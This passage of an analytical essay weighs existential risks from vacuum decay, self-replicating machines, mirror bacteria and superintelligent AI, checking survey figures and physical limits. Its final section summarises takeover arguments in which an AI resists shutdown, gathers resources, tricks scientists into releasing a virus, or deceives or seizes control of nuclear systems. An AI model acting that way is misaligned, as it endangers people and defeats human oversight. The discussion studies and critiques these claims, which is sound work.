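A hole of the most effective size can still speed up the decay enormously. If the wall is a hundredth as thick as the radius at which a bubble could appear by tunnelling, such a hole roughly halves the exponent, by Geller and Telem's formula. In the standard example they use, the exponent would still be at least about 70,000, so the decay would never happen in practice. For very small holes, the rate returns to that of empty space. *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse* (2025) also finds only a weak effect, which is greatest at an intermediate mass, and recommends reassessing the limits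 on early black holes.

These results aren't conclusive for the Higgs field. Geller and Telem only consider spherical bubbles with thin walls. *Thermal false vacuum decay near black holes is aspherical* finds that bubbles near a hole in balance with its surroundings are not spherical, so calculations that assume a sphere may miss the easiest route to decay. But *False vacuum decay around black holes* (2026), which calculates the process from first principles in three spatial dimensions, concludes that black holes most likely can't set off decay, including in the Higgs case. Hawking radiation thins out with distance from the hole, which makes it harder for the radiation to form a large enough bubble.

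*Vacuum Decay and Baryogenesis Associated with Primordial Black Holes at Finite Temperature* (2026) is more favourable to seeding. It suggests that holes about as large as the bubble may significantly reduce the exponent, but it concerns the hot early universe, where the surroundings also supply heat. *Destroying the universe* gives an 80 per cent chance that the suppression survives. That seems reasonable, and perhaps slightly low given how many recent calculations agree.

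### What physicists think the odds are

In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) report what they believe is the first structured survey of experts on this subject. They identified 105 researchers with suitable expertise and received 20 replies, mostly from people who had published on vacuum decay.

They first asked how likely it is that our vacuum is false. The mean answer was 45.6 per cent, but the answers fell into three groups. Seven people gave 70 to 95 per cent, mostly because the Standard Model predicts it. Another seven gave 0 to 10 per cent, many of them because they distrust the Standard Model at energies beyond those at which it has been tested. The remaining six answered 50 per cent, often to say that nobody can know.

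The second question was how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably induce decay, on purpose or by accident, if the vacuum is false. Stone and colleagues give a mean of 18.8 per cent, but this is probably a mistake. They list eleven answers of 0 per cent, five between 90 and 100, one of 10 and one of 50. Even if the two answers they don't describe were both zero, the mean would be at least 25.5 per cent. The standard deviation they report, 42 percentage points, is also too large for answers between 0 and 100 with a mean of 18.8, but it fits the listed answers well.

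The corrected mean still matches almost nobody's opinion, since more than half the respondents said zero and a quarter said at least 90 per cent. A forum version of the survey, *Vacuum Decay*, reports that the mean rises to 36.3 per cent among people who had published on the subject and rated their own answers highly. That figure may contain the same error, and the group is tiny. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared newspaper stories about dangerous colliders. Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear led some respondents to give lower estimates.

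*Destroying the universe* estimates that a galactic civilisation would have about a 25 per cent chance of being able to trigger decay. It combines two separate ways in which the vacuum might be false:

| Step | Higgs field | Quantum gravity |
|---|---|---|
| The vacuum is false in this way | 70% (90% for the measured values × 80% for trusting the Standard Model) | 80% |
| If so, a civilisation could trigger decay | about 15% (10% with a Higgs wave, 6% with black holes) | 20% |
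| Both | about 10% | 16% |

The 6 per cent for black holes is a 20 per cent chance that they work as seeds times a 30 per cent chance that someone could make them. If the two columns are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − (0.9 × 0.84), or about 24 per cent.

Most of the total comes from quantum gravity, about which the least is known. The 80 per cent is based mainly on string theory, a leading candidate for a theory of quantum gravity, which appears to allow a vast number of vacua, most of them false. The 20 per cent is admittedly a guess, because nobody knows what a trigger would look like. The 10 per cent for a Higgs wave is based on an earlier version of Strumia's paper, which did not include the electron beams.

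The essay and the survey differ less than they seem to, because nearly all of the difference is about whether the vacuum is false. The essay gives a chance of about 90 per cent that the vacuum is false in one way or another, so its overall figure of 25 per cent implies a chance of about 28 per cent that decay can be triggered if the vacuum is false, compared with a corrected survey mean of at least 25.5 per cent.

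### Has nature already tried everything?

Four of the physicists who answered zero to the second question argued that anything able to trigger vacuum decay would already have done so. The universe began hot and dense, and natural versions of any experiment we might attempt have had almost 14 billion years to occur.

This argument works well for ordinary colliders, but it assumes that technology can only repeat what nature does. Laboratories have already cooled atoms to less than a billionth of a degree above absolute zero, colder than any known place in nature. The early universe was hot, but heat alone is very unlikely to make the Higgs vacuum decay, and cosmic rays collide only two or three at a time. If the trigger for decay is a thousand Higgs bosons in a precise arrangement, that arrangement has probably never occurred naturally.

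The five people who answered 90 per cent or more reasoned instead that a sufficiently motivated civilisation with arbitrarily advanced technology could do anything the laws of physics permit. Some suggested an accelerator as large as the Sun, or artificial black holes.

That principle is too strong. The laws of motion allow a broken egg to put itself back together if every molecule involved moves in exactly the right way, but this doesn't mean anyone can make the molecules move that way. The incoming Higgs wave poses a similar problem, because it is the reverse of a burst that spreads out in all directions. Whether a machine can produce the wave depends on the forces and particles available to its builder, and Strumia considered electron beams to try to find out.

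The wording of the question may have widened the split. People who take "arbitrarily advanced technology" to mean "anything physically possible" have almost answered the question. The useful reading for judging a danger is to imagine real machines, which requires considering how they would work.

### Who would do it, and what it would mean for a civilisation among the stars

Vacuum decay would kill whoever triggered it, so it would be a strange choice of weapon except as a threat. *Vacuum Decay* mentions threats, research accidents and a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale as possible causes. Strumia adds a possible economic motive, speculating that intense beams pressing on the bubble from all sides could contain it while someone collected the energy. In one of his examples, a bubble about 10⁻¹⁶ metres across would release around 10²⁸ joules, more than the black hole for a starship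 contains. After that, containing the bubble would take more energy than it had released, unless a black hole could swallow the remains, and losing control of it even once would be fatal.

Spreading to other planets protects a civilisation from asteroids, disease and even a black hole that swallows its home planet, but not from vacuum decay. Jordan Stone (2025), who led the survey, argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that settling the galaxy would increase the risk. Each independent settlement would be another place where someone might set off the decay, and a single occurrence would eventually destroy them all.

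If each of n settlements has a chance p of triggering decay in a given century, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 billion settlements with a chance of one in a trillion each, this is about 10 per cent over a century, 63 per cent over a thousand years and more than 99.99 per cent over ten thousand years. Stone concludes that such a catastrophe is practically certain in the long run if it is possible at all, and that nobody should travel to other stars until there is a way to govern them. He admits that the government he describes comes close to God, because it would need to know every way to cause such a disaster, watch for all of them and have the power to stop anyone.

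The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that p stays above some minimum and that the settlements act independently. If the trigger is physically impossible, p is zero and the number of settlements is irrelevant. Stone gives vacuum decay a 50 per cent chance of being possible. This is close to the survey's mean for a false vacuum, but it does not allow for doubt about whether anyone could trigger the decay. The settlements might also share values, or copies of the same AI system, that would stop them all from trying. Stone accepts this in his follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, and considers it one of the strongest reasons to be less alarmed.

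The follow-up also suggests limiting how much energy and matter any one civilisation may own, because it assumes that vacuum decay would take at least the energy of a star. Strumia's figures give reason to doubt that this limit would help. If the electron beams worked, the electrons themselves would carry no more energy than a few litres of petrol, which even a small settlement could supply. Inspectors would do better to look for enormous accelerators, which are hard to hide.

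One reader of the essay also objected that most disasters on a galactic scale either allow a defence or depend on shaky physics. Vacuum decay allows no defence, so only the point about shaky physics applies to it. Another reader pointed out that probes travelling away from each other at close to the speed of light could end up permanently out of each other's reach because the universe is expanding. A decay could then destroy most, but not all, of what a civilisation had built.

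*Destroying the universe* tests this idea with a simple model in which every settled galaxy has some chance of starting a bubble. If settlers spread at almost the speed of light, the galaxies at the frontier survive, since a bubble that starts behind them can't catch up. More galaxies also survive if settlers take a long time to trigger the decay, because a late bubble can cover less of the expanding universe. If settlers spread too slowly, the bubbles overtake the frontier, and the share of galaxies that survive falls exponentially with the number of triggers.

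## Self-replicating machines and mirror bacteria

Vacuum decay could start from a tiny trigger because the vacuum would supply the energy. A self-replicator, a machine or organism that copies itself using materials from its surroundings, could also start small and do damage on a planetary scale, getting its energy from whatever it consumed.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described the best-known version of this danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book describes assemblers, microscopic machines that would build things by putting atoms in chosen places. An assembler that could build another assembler would be a self-replicator. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as grey goo. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle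 trace the worry back to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson.

### A hundred doublings

A replicator with the mass of a bacterium, about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, would need about 100 doublings for its copies to total 10¹⁵ kilograms, roughly the mass of the carbon in all living things. This is an increase by a factor of 10³⁰, and every ten doublings multiply the mass by about a thousand.

The fastest bacteria double in 15 to 20 minutes. At 20 minutes each, 100 doublings take 33 hours. A machine that copied itself every 100 seconds would need less than three hours.

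Nearly all of the damage comes at the end. After 80 doublings the copies weigh a billion kilograms, a millionth of the final total, and after 90 they have reached a thousandth. Anyone who first noticed the replicators then would have ten doublings left to stop them, which would take a little over three hours at the bacterial rate.

Real bacteria have had billions of years to do this and never have. They run out of food, foul their surroundings with waste, or are killed by viruses and predators. The arithmetic only shows how fast replicators would multiply if nothing limited them, so the danger depends on what the limits are.

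### Freitas's limits

The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas made the first serious attempt to calculate the limits on self-replicating machines consuming the biosphere. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), he estimated that the smallest machine able to copy itself from living matter would contain about 70 million atoms and take around 100 seconds to make a copy. He then examined what would slow its replication.

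Most such machines could not consume rock because it contains very little fuel. Living things supply both energy and carbon, the main ingredient of the diamond-like materials in Drexler's designs. But the designs also need sulphur, and living things contain much less of it than the machines would. This shortage could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a designer might find a substitute for sulphur.

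Replicators would also need time to travel. Wind moves at about 10 metres per second, so replicators from a single place would take nearly a month to cover the Earth. Starting from 10,000 evenly spaced places would cut this to about six hours. An accident that started in one place would therefore spread much more slowly than an attack planned to start in many.

Freitas considered waste heat a tighter limit. Drexler estimated that building a kilogram of such machinery with foreseeable methods would release about 100 million joules. Replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only 4 °C would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Freitas thought this much warming was close to the level climate scientists would notice at once. Faster replicators would run hotter and be easier to detect from orbit.

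The figure of 20 months is probably too high. Freitas seems to have multiplied the 100 million joules by the entire mass of living things, about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, although he calculated that at most 23 per cent of it could become replicators. Correcting for this reduces the time to about four to six months. People would still have time to notice, since the machines would release about 500 times as much heat as humanity's entire energy use.

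The heat limit also depends on how much heat the machines release as they build. Drexler thought that building a kilogram might, in theory, release only 100,000 joules. Freitas calculated that, at that efficiency, the last doubling could take as little as 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in living things. He knew of no design that could achieve this, but a superintelligence might find one. Intelligence could therefore do more to overcome this limit than to reduce the energy needed to make a black hole.

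Freitas also considered replicators that would grow on something other than living matter before harming it:

| Scenario | What the replicators would live on | Freitas's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grey plankton | Methane and carbon dioxide in the sea | Their heat would reveal them once they totalled about 20,000 tonnes |
| Grey dust | Gases in the air, and sunlight | Two days to block the Sun, with 3.5 hours between 1 per cent dimming and full coverage |
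| Grey lichen | Rock and sunlight | 2.6 years to equal the mass of all living things |

Grey dust would leave the least time to respond, but the two-day estimate doesn't include the weeks the wind would need to spread it from one place. Freitas suggested that sensitive dust monitors could give an earlier warning. Defenders would then launch 88 kilograms of robots from each of a million sites to sweep the air with extremely fine nets.

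He argued that defenders would have the advantage because they could prepare in advance and because destroying a complex machine is easier than building one. But they would have this advantage only if they already had vast numbers of equally advanced machines when the attack began. The computer scientist Bill Joy objected that such a defensive system would itself be dangerous, since it might malfunction and attack living things.

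### The dispute over whether assemblers could work

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He pointed out that a single machine placing a billion atoms per second would take about 19 million years to assemble 12 grams of carbon, so assemblers would have to copy themselves to make anything useful.

Smalley called his main objections "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, and an assembler would need an arm to control each of them. The arms would themselves be made of atoms, so they would not all fit into the tiny space where the reaction happens. An arm would also be unable to release some atoms because they would stick to it.

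Drexler replied that his machines did not need fingers for individual atoms, because they would bring reactive molecules together in the right position to react by ordinary chemistry. He gave the example of the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells. In a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and so could not make many of the materials Drexler wanted. Drexler said that he was proposing dry, mechanical systems that did not use enzymes.

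The exchange did not settle the matter. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build complex things, including parts of other ribosomes, but they are poor evidence that a machine working without water could build diamond. Grey goo would be harder still to build, because it would also have to digest many kinds of living tissue outdoors. Freitas thought such machines would require a long, deliberate effort and were highly unlikely to arise by accident.

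Drexler later stopped treating free-living replicators as necessary for nanotechnology. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need them. The announcement of the paper, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), says the process can be entirely non-biological and inherently safe. Their proposed nanofactory would hold its machines in fixed positions and feed them prepared chemicals. It could build a second factory, but neither could move around or consume living things for raw material.

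This removes the main reason anyone would build a dangerous replicator by mistake. It does not prevent someone from building one on purpose, as hostile machines do in some AI takeover stories, and even according to the announcement, runaway replicators are possible under the laws of physics.

### A bacterium in mirror image

There is much less doubt that living replicators are possible, because bacteria already copy themselves from materials they find in nature. Some biologists now worry about a bacterium that could do this while escaping much of what limits other bacteria.

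Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms that, like left and right gloves, cannot be turned to match each other. Chemists call this chirality, or handedness. Known life almost always builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium is a hypothetical bacterium in which all of these molecules have the opposite handedness.

On its own, a mirror bacterium would work just like the bacterium it mirrors. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that it could not evolve from existing life and would have to be made, because evolution proceeds in small steps and cannot reverse so many molecules at once.

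A mirror bacterium's differences would appear when it interacted with ordinary life. Mirror-image glucose tastes sweet but gives the body no energy, because the enzymes that process glucose don't fit it. Immune systems also recognise many invaders by the shapes of their molecules. Some of the most important immune responses start when immune cells cut an invader's proteins into pieces and display them to other cells. In experiments that Adamala and colleagues cite, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

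Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut. A healthy immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria might survive and multiply. *Microbial Primer*, a short introduction to mirror bacteria for microbiologists, notes that they could be extremely dangerous even without toxins, since uncontrolled growth could be enough to harm the host. Plants and animals might be vulnerable for similar reasons.

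Viruses and predators kill huge numbers of bacteria in soil and water. A virus has to use a bacterium's machinery to copy itself, but a mirror bacterium's machinery could not read an ordinary virus's genes. Many predators might also be unable to eat mirror bacteria, and most of the antibiotics that competing microbes release might not affect them.

### The warning of December 2024

*Confronting risks of mirror life* appeared in *Science* with 38 authors from ten countries. Think Global Health reports that they included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. According to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, a technical report of almost 300 pages by 24 authors accompanied the paper.

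Some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror life themselves. One signatory, the geneticist George Church, had promoted it in *Regenesis*, a book he wrote with Ed Regis. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the two imagined a separate industrial biology that would not interact with other life or catch its infections. The same property was the main reason for concern in the 2024 warning. Scientists writing in *Science* had already warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

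Adamala and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They stressed that their analysis was uncertain and that most of them had been sceptical at first. According to the technical report, quoted by Micah Hanks in The Debrief, losing a few important species could disrupt whole ecosystems. The Scientist's headline, *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (2025), goes further than the warning, which mainly concerned plants, animals and people and did not imply that every ordinary microbe would die.

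"Confronting risks of mirror life", a 2024 paper in Science, estimated that mirror life was at least a decade away and would need major technical advances. Later estimates range from 10 to 30 years, and The Scientist puts the cost at about $500 million. A government or a large company could afford that, and the technical advances could come sooner if AI speeds up research.

Adamala and colleagues asked governments not to permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and asked funders to make clear that they would not support it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They did not ask for new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

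Their proposal also covers mirror bacteria with built-in safeguards. A bacterium that depends on a nutrient found only in laboratories might lose that dependence through evolution or human error. They argued that once a safe version existed, someone else could fairly easily make an unsafe one.

### How strong is the case?

The US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop at which experts disagreed about how a mirror bacterium would fare in nature. Several participants said the evidence needed to judge the threat was missing. In slides published by the National Academies, one speaker traced most of the proposed danger to the assumptions that mirror life would have few predators and that immune systems would not recognise it.

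Mirror bacteria might struggle to spread because they could not use many ordinary nutrients that have a handedness, so they would depend more on simple molecules that don't. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage but say that these molecules are plentiful enough in many environments, and that common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on them.

A simple model shows how slower growth and lower mortality would balance. Suppose both kinds of bacteria live on the same nutrient, and each population grows at the rate

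growth rate = aZ − d

where Z is the amount of nutrient, a measures how well the bacterium uses it, and d is its death rate. Ordinary bacteria multiply and use up the nutrient until growth equals death, which leaves Z = d/a. A few mirror bacteria arriving at that point, with their own values a′ and d′, will increase if a′/d′ is greater than a/d.

Mirror bacteria that used the nutrient only a quarter as well as ordinary bacteria would slowly spread if they died a fifth as often, but would disappear if they died half as often. So they could be dangerous despite growing poorly if enough of their enemies failed to kill them. Nobody knows the real numbers, which probably vary between environments.

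The other assumption is also only partly supported. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), even the technical report says some immune defences might still respond. These include one branch of the complement system, a group of blood proteins that attack microbes, and some small proteins that kill bacteria. It is also unclear whether the immune cells that swallow microbes could kill mirror bacteria.

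Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, point to the anthrax bacterium, whose outer layer is built from right-handed amino acids, the opposite of those in its proteins. In mice, an experimental vaccine containing this material produced antibodies that helped immune cells swallow the bacterium. They conclude that mammals would not be completely defenceless against mirror bacteria, but they doubt that such antibodies would be enough without the immune responses that depend on cutting up proteins.

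Medicine could help some patients. Antibiotics without handedness should work on mirror bacteria as well as ordinary ones, and the mirror image of a standard antibiotic should kill a mirror bacterium. Scientists can test part of this without making a mirror cell, by trying mirror-image drugs on ordinary bacteria. By symmetry, if the mirror image of a drug does nothing to an ordinary bacterium, the ordinary drug should do nothing to a mirror one.

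*Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*, a preprint from Panoplia Laboratories, describes experiments with mirror-image antibiotics and protein fragments. A reviewer, who thought the findings added little to earlier work, said that neither worked. This supports the fear that existing drugs and simple vaccines would often fail. Even successful treatments would not protect forests or wild animals, and Adamala and colleagues doubt that anyone could spread countermeasures through the whole environment.

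Imperiale and Casadevall also raise the possibility that mirror microbes already exist undetected, since scientists cannot grow most microbes in a laboratory. If so, the living world may be able to cope with them. The pair stress that there is no evidence for this, so it is a reason to search for mirror microbes but not to build them.

The essay *Mirror Life* objects to banning the research outright. It cites recombinant DNA and genetically modified organisms, which brought benefits but not the disasters people had predicted. This record is a fair reason to avoid overreacting, but it is weak evidence about mirror bacteria, because scientists worked under safety rules in some of those cases and the organisms they modified had the same handedness as their predators and hosts.

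The claim that mirror bacteria could cause widespread harm is plausible but unproven. Each of its two central assumptions could be partly wrong. But if released bacteria did thrive, nobody could recall them, so the benefits of creating them would have to be very large to justify the risk.

### Responses since the warning

The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) records that participants at a British government roundtable in January 2025 wanted a clear distinction between mirror molecules and mirror organisms, so that rules on organisms would not obstruct useful research. Imperiale and Casadevall similarly think that most mirror molecules are worth pursuing but that the risks of mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits. They report that this was the consensus of the meetings held over the previous year and a half.

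Some people still see benefits in mirror life. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes symposia in Japan where a speaker argued that it could speed up the development of drugs and new materials such as mirror silk. Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria might be useful for making mirror proteins, but point out that chemists can make these proteins in other ways.

At the National Academies workshop, one participant suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a sensible place to stop, because it could be an important step towards a self-replicating cell. Others thought that large natural obstacles might remain after that. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which eleven of the *Science* authors advise, had requested the workshop, so the review was not entirely independent, though the range of disagreement it recorded suggests that it was more than a formality.

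The law professor Alta Charo told the workshop that a draft report by a UNESCO bioethics committee called for a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, but that nobody had the power to enforce it. She also warned that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is really a ban. Adamala and colleagues do give a criterion, compelling evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, but they don't specify what evidence would be enough.

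Public statements about funding have been less definite than the request in *Science*. In January 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the British government would restrict public funding for research meant to develop mirror life. The minister Patrick Vallance replied that the government wanted innovation to be responsible and secure, and that his department worked with academics, businesses and funders, according to Parallel Parliament's *Molecular Biology* (2025). BBC Science Focus reports that no group is known to be trying to create mirror organisms, although the European Union, the United States and China have funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019.

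### Why the bacterium is the more serious danger

Grey goo and mirror bacteria would both be dangerous because they might multiply faster than anything could destroy them. To make grey goo, someone would have to invent a new kind of machine and then make it able to survive outdoors. A mirror bacterium would use the same chemistry as an existing organism, but with mirror-image molecules, so there is little doubt that it could work. The main uncertainty is how well it would survive outside a laboratory.

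The most reassuring of Freitas's limits would also not apply to the bacterium. Grey goo would heat the planet because it would convert most of the living world into machines. A pathogen can kill a host many times its own mass, so it could do enormous damage without producing enough heat for a satellite to detect. Doctors, farmers and biologists would have to discover it through its victims, perhaps after it had become common in soil or water.

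Both dangers prompted calls to halt work before anyone had built a replicator. Freitas asked for an immediate international moratorium on artificial replicators that could forage for themselves. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) describes two broader proposals: Joy wanted people to give up several emerging technologies altogether, and the campaign organisation ETC called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

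In 2004 Freitas and Merkle argued that attempts to block nanotechnology research would fail and would mainly hold back responsible groups that might otherwise develop defences. This is a strong objection to a ban on a whole field, but a weaker one to the proposal on mirror life, which would leave most research on mirror molecules alone. Scientists can use those molecules to study immune responses and develop ways to detect mirror bacteria, so they can work on defences without creating the bacteria.

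## A superintelligence that uses means nobody has specified

Freitas could calculate limits on grey goo because Drexler had described how it would work. Writers who fear a superintelligence often decline to describe its weapon, and they argue that this doesn't weaken their case. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence could discover technologies that people cannot foresee.
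2. It could build those technologies and use them.
3. It would have goals that people obstruct, or that it could pursue without caring whether they survive.
4. It would therefore probably destroy humanity, and our inability to name the means is no reassurance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think the outcome is about as certain as a human losing to Stockfish, the leading chess program. *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, makes the same case more briefly.

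### Squirrels and chess

On Triggernometry, Roman Yampolskiy compared people to squirrels, which know nothing about guns or traps and so could never explain how humans might kill them all. When people ask him how a superintelligence would destroy humanity, he replies that they are really asking how he would do it.

On his podcast, Lex Fridman objected that this kind of creativity is limited. He said people can list the ways to kill on a huge scale, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and defend against them. Yampolskiy answered that the list is limited only by our imagination, and that a much cleverer mind could do new research in physics and biology.

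A squirrel that felt safe because it couldn't imagine a gun would be making a mistake. But making guns took mines, furnaces and much trial and error as well as intelligence, and people as clever as we are lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone made one. Squirrels have also survived us. People in Britain have spent decades trying to get rid of grey squirrels, and there are still millions of them. The comparison therefore supports the first premise much better than the second.

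It is sometimes possible to predict a result without predicting how it will come about. Hardly anyone can guess the moves of the chess program Stockfish, but everyone knows it will win. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks people to imagine the world as a larger chess board on which machines make better moves than we do.

The prediction depends on the starting position, though. Both chess players begin with the same pieces, and a beginner could beat Stockfish if Stockfish had only a king. A new superintelligence would start with whatever computers and permissions its developers gave it, while people would control the power stations, factories and armies. MIRI replies that real life offers far more kinds of move than chess, so the cleverer side has more ways to make up for a bad start. That is true, but the analogy doesn't show how large a disadvantage intelligence can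 overcome.

### Why it might act against people

The third premise can hold even if the machine hates no one. MIRI argues that any system able to complete long, difficult projects must keep pursuing a goal when something gets in its way. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, more control and no risk of being switched off. People use resources the machine could use, and they might build a rival. Yampolskiy's example is a machine that freezes the planet because computers run more efficiently in the cold.

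MIRI also expects that the waste and heat from self-replicating machinery could alone make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Freitas's figures for grey goo give a similar timescale once corrected, so the estimate is reasonable if such machinery can work.

MIRI thinks developers don't know how to give the machine goals that would avoid the danger. Training changes how an AI system behaves but doesn't show what goals it is pursuing. Evolution, for example, favoured humans who reproduced, but it left them with a taste for sweet and fatty food even when it harms them. MIRI compares humanity's prospects to a lottery in which nearly every ticket loses, because most possible goals would be bad for people.

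MIRI is right that not knowing the details doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely. But the odds depend on how an AI's goals are selected. Developers train AI systems on human writing and keep the ones that people find useful, so the resulting goals are not a random sample of all possible goals. That selection may still be far too weak, as MIRI believes, but we can't establish this by counting possible goals.

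A related argument makes no assumption about an AI's goals. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, start with how developers make AI systems, which is by adjusting them until they behave as desired, without understanding the resulting mechanism. Such systems are more likely to do something unintended, and if they are powerful the consequences may be catastrophic. The paper also gives two replies. Drug developers often rely on trial and error too, so AI may be less unusual than it seems, and a risk can be unusually high for a technology without being large enough to threaten humanity as a whole.

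MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene soon. If the three premises were equally probable, each given the ones before it, each would need a probability of about 97 per cent to produce that figure, even if superintelligence were certain to arrive.

MIRI defends its confidence partly by arguing that a superintelligence could prepare many attacks at once and would need only one to succeed. Ten independent attempts with a 20 per cent chance each would give an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. But attempts that all need access to a laboratory, or all rely on nobody noticing, will tend to fail together.

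The speed of AI progress also matters. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *The Problem* relies on a very fast rise from near-human AI to something far stronger, and said the two might be three years apart. Developers could use that time to study the weaker systems and prepare.

### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, for a total of three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he also wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that AI systems would soon "acquire real power and resources".

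Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Alignment means making AI systems do what their developers intend. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He later added that the risk from present models was low; he was worried about AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent.

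Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said some of the messaging could be marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both close to going public. Coxon had denied that it was a marketing stunt.

Marketing is a poor explanation for a resignation that accuses the company of gambling with people's lives. Researchers inside these companies also know things about unreleased systems that outsiders do not, but mostly about how capable AI is becoming and how well developers can control it. They can't learn from this whether an engineered disease could reach every inhabited island. Hubinger presented his figure as a personal view, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that there is no scientific way to determine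 such odds.

In a report that Scripps News also published, CNN asked how software would kill everyone. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project who used to work at MIRI, said that scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, and that a much smarter system might trick a scientist into making and releasing a deadly virus.

Soares suggested that an AI might make new organisms itself in an automated laboratory. It might also rely on robots that can build power plants, factories and more robots. At some point the machines would no longer need people, and he thinks this could happen without anyone noticing. But he is less worried about any of these methods than about an AI that could "start from almost nothing and wind up with its own nukes", or with something more advanced.

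Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could prove them wrong. The claim that a superintelligence would find some way to kill everyone seems to fail this test. If engineers showed that a superintelligence could not use a virus or a nuclear weapon, defenders of the claim could always say it would use something else.

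The claim could still be true, and its opposite is also hard to test, because nobody can examine every technology that might exist. But some steps in the argument can be tested before any disaster. Researchers can measure whether AI systems resist being switched off, whether they can run a laboratory experiment from start to finish, and how much they speed up research. People who believe the argument could say which results would lower their estimates, and Khlaaf's complaint is fair if they don't.

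Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, objected that a good design is not enough to make a pathogen. He compared making one to building a Lego model without instructions. The temperature, the order of the steps and the surroundings all matter, and one mistake can ruin everything. If a good design were enough, he said, drug design would be very easy. He also pointed out that blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, and he credited law enforcement and controls on supplies with keeping the weapons rare.

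Xing's point is a strong argument against the idea that an AI could go straight from a design to a working virus. It is a weaker argument against the idea that an AI could succeed after many failed attempts. The controls he mentions would matter most in that case, because repeated attempts use up supplies that someone has to order.

### RAND's search for a method that would work

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, had already tried to make the question testable in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, so a single convincing scenario would refute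 it. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and did not count disasters that left survivors able to rebuild.

The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, and the team concluded that extinction was unlikely even if an AI launched them all. People are too numerous and too spread out for the warheads to hit everyone directly, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland.

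The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the three ways RAND considered for AI to cause a nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, the AI might deceive the people in charge with propaganda or false data, or it might gain control of the systems without permission. RAND found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction.

Khlaaf adds that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet. She notes that someone had to use a USB drive to bring in Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. But Stuxnet also counts against her argument, because it shows that malware can reach a facility that is cut off from the internet.

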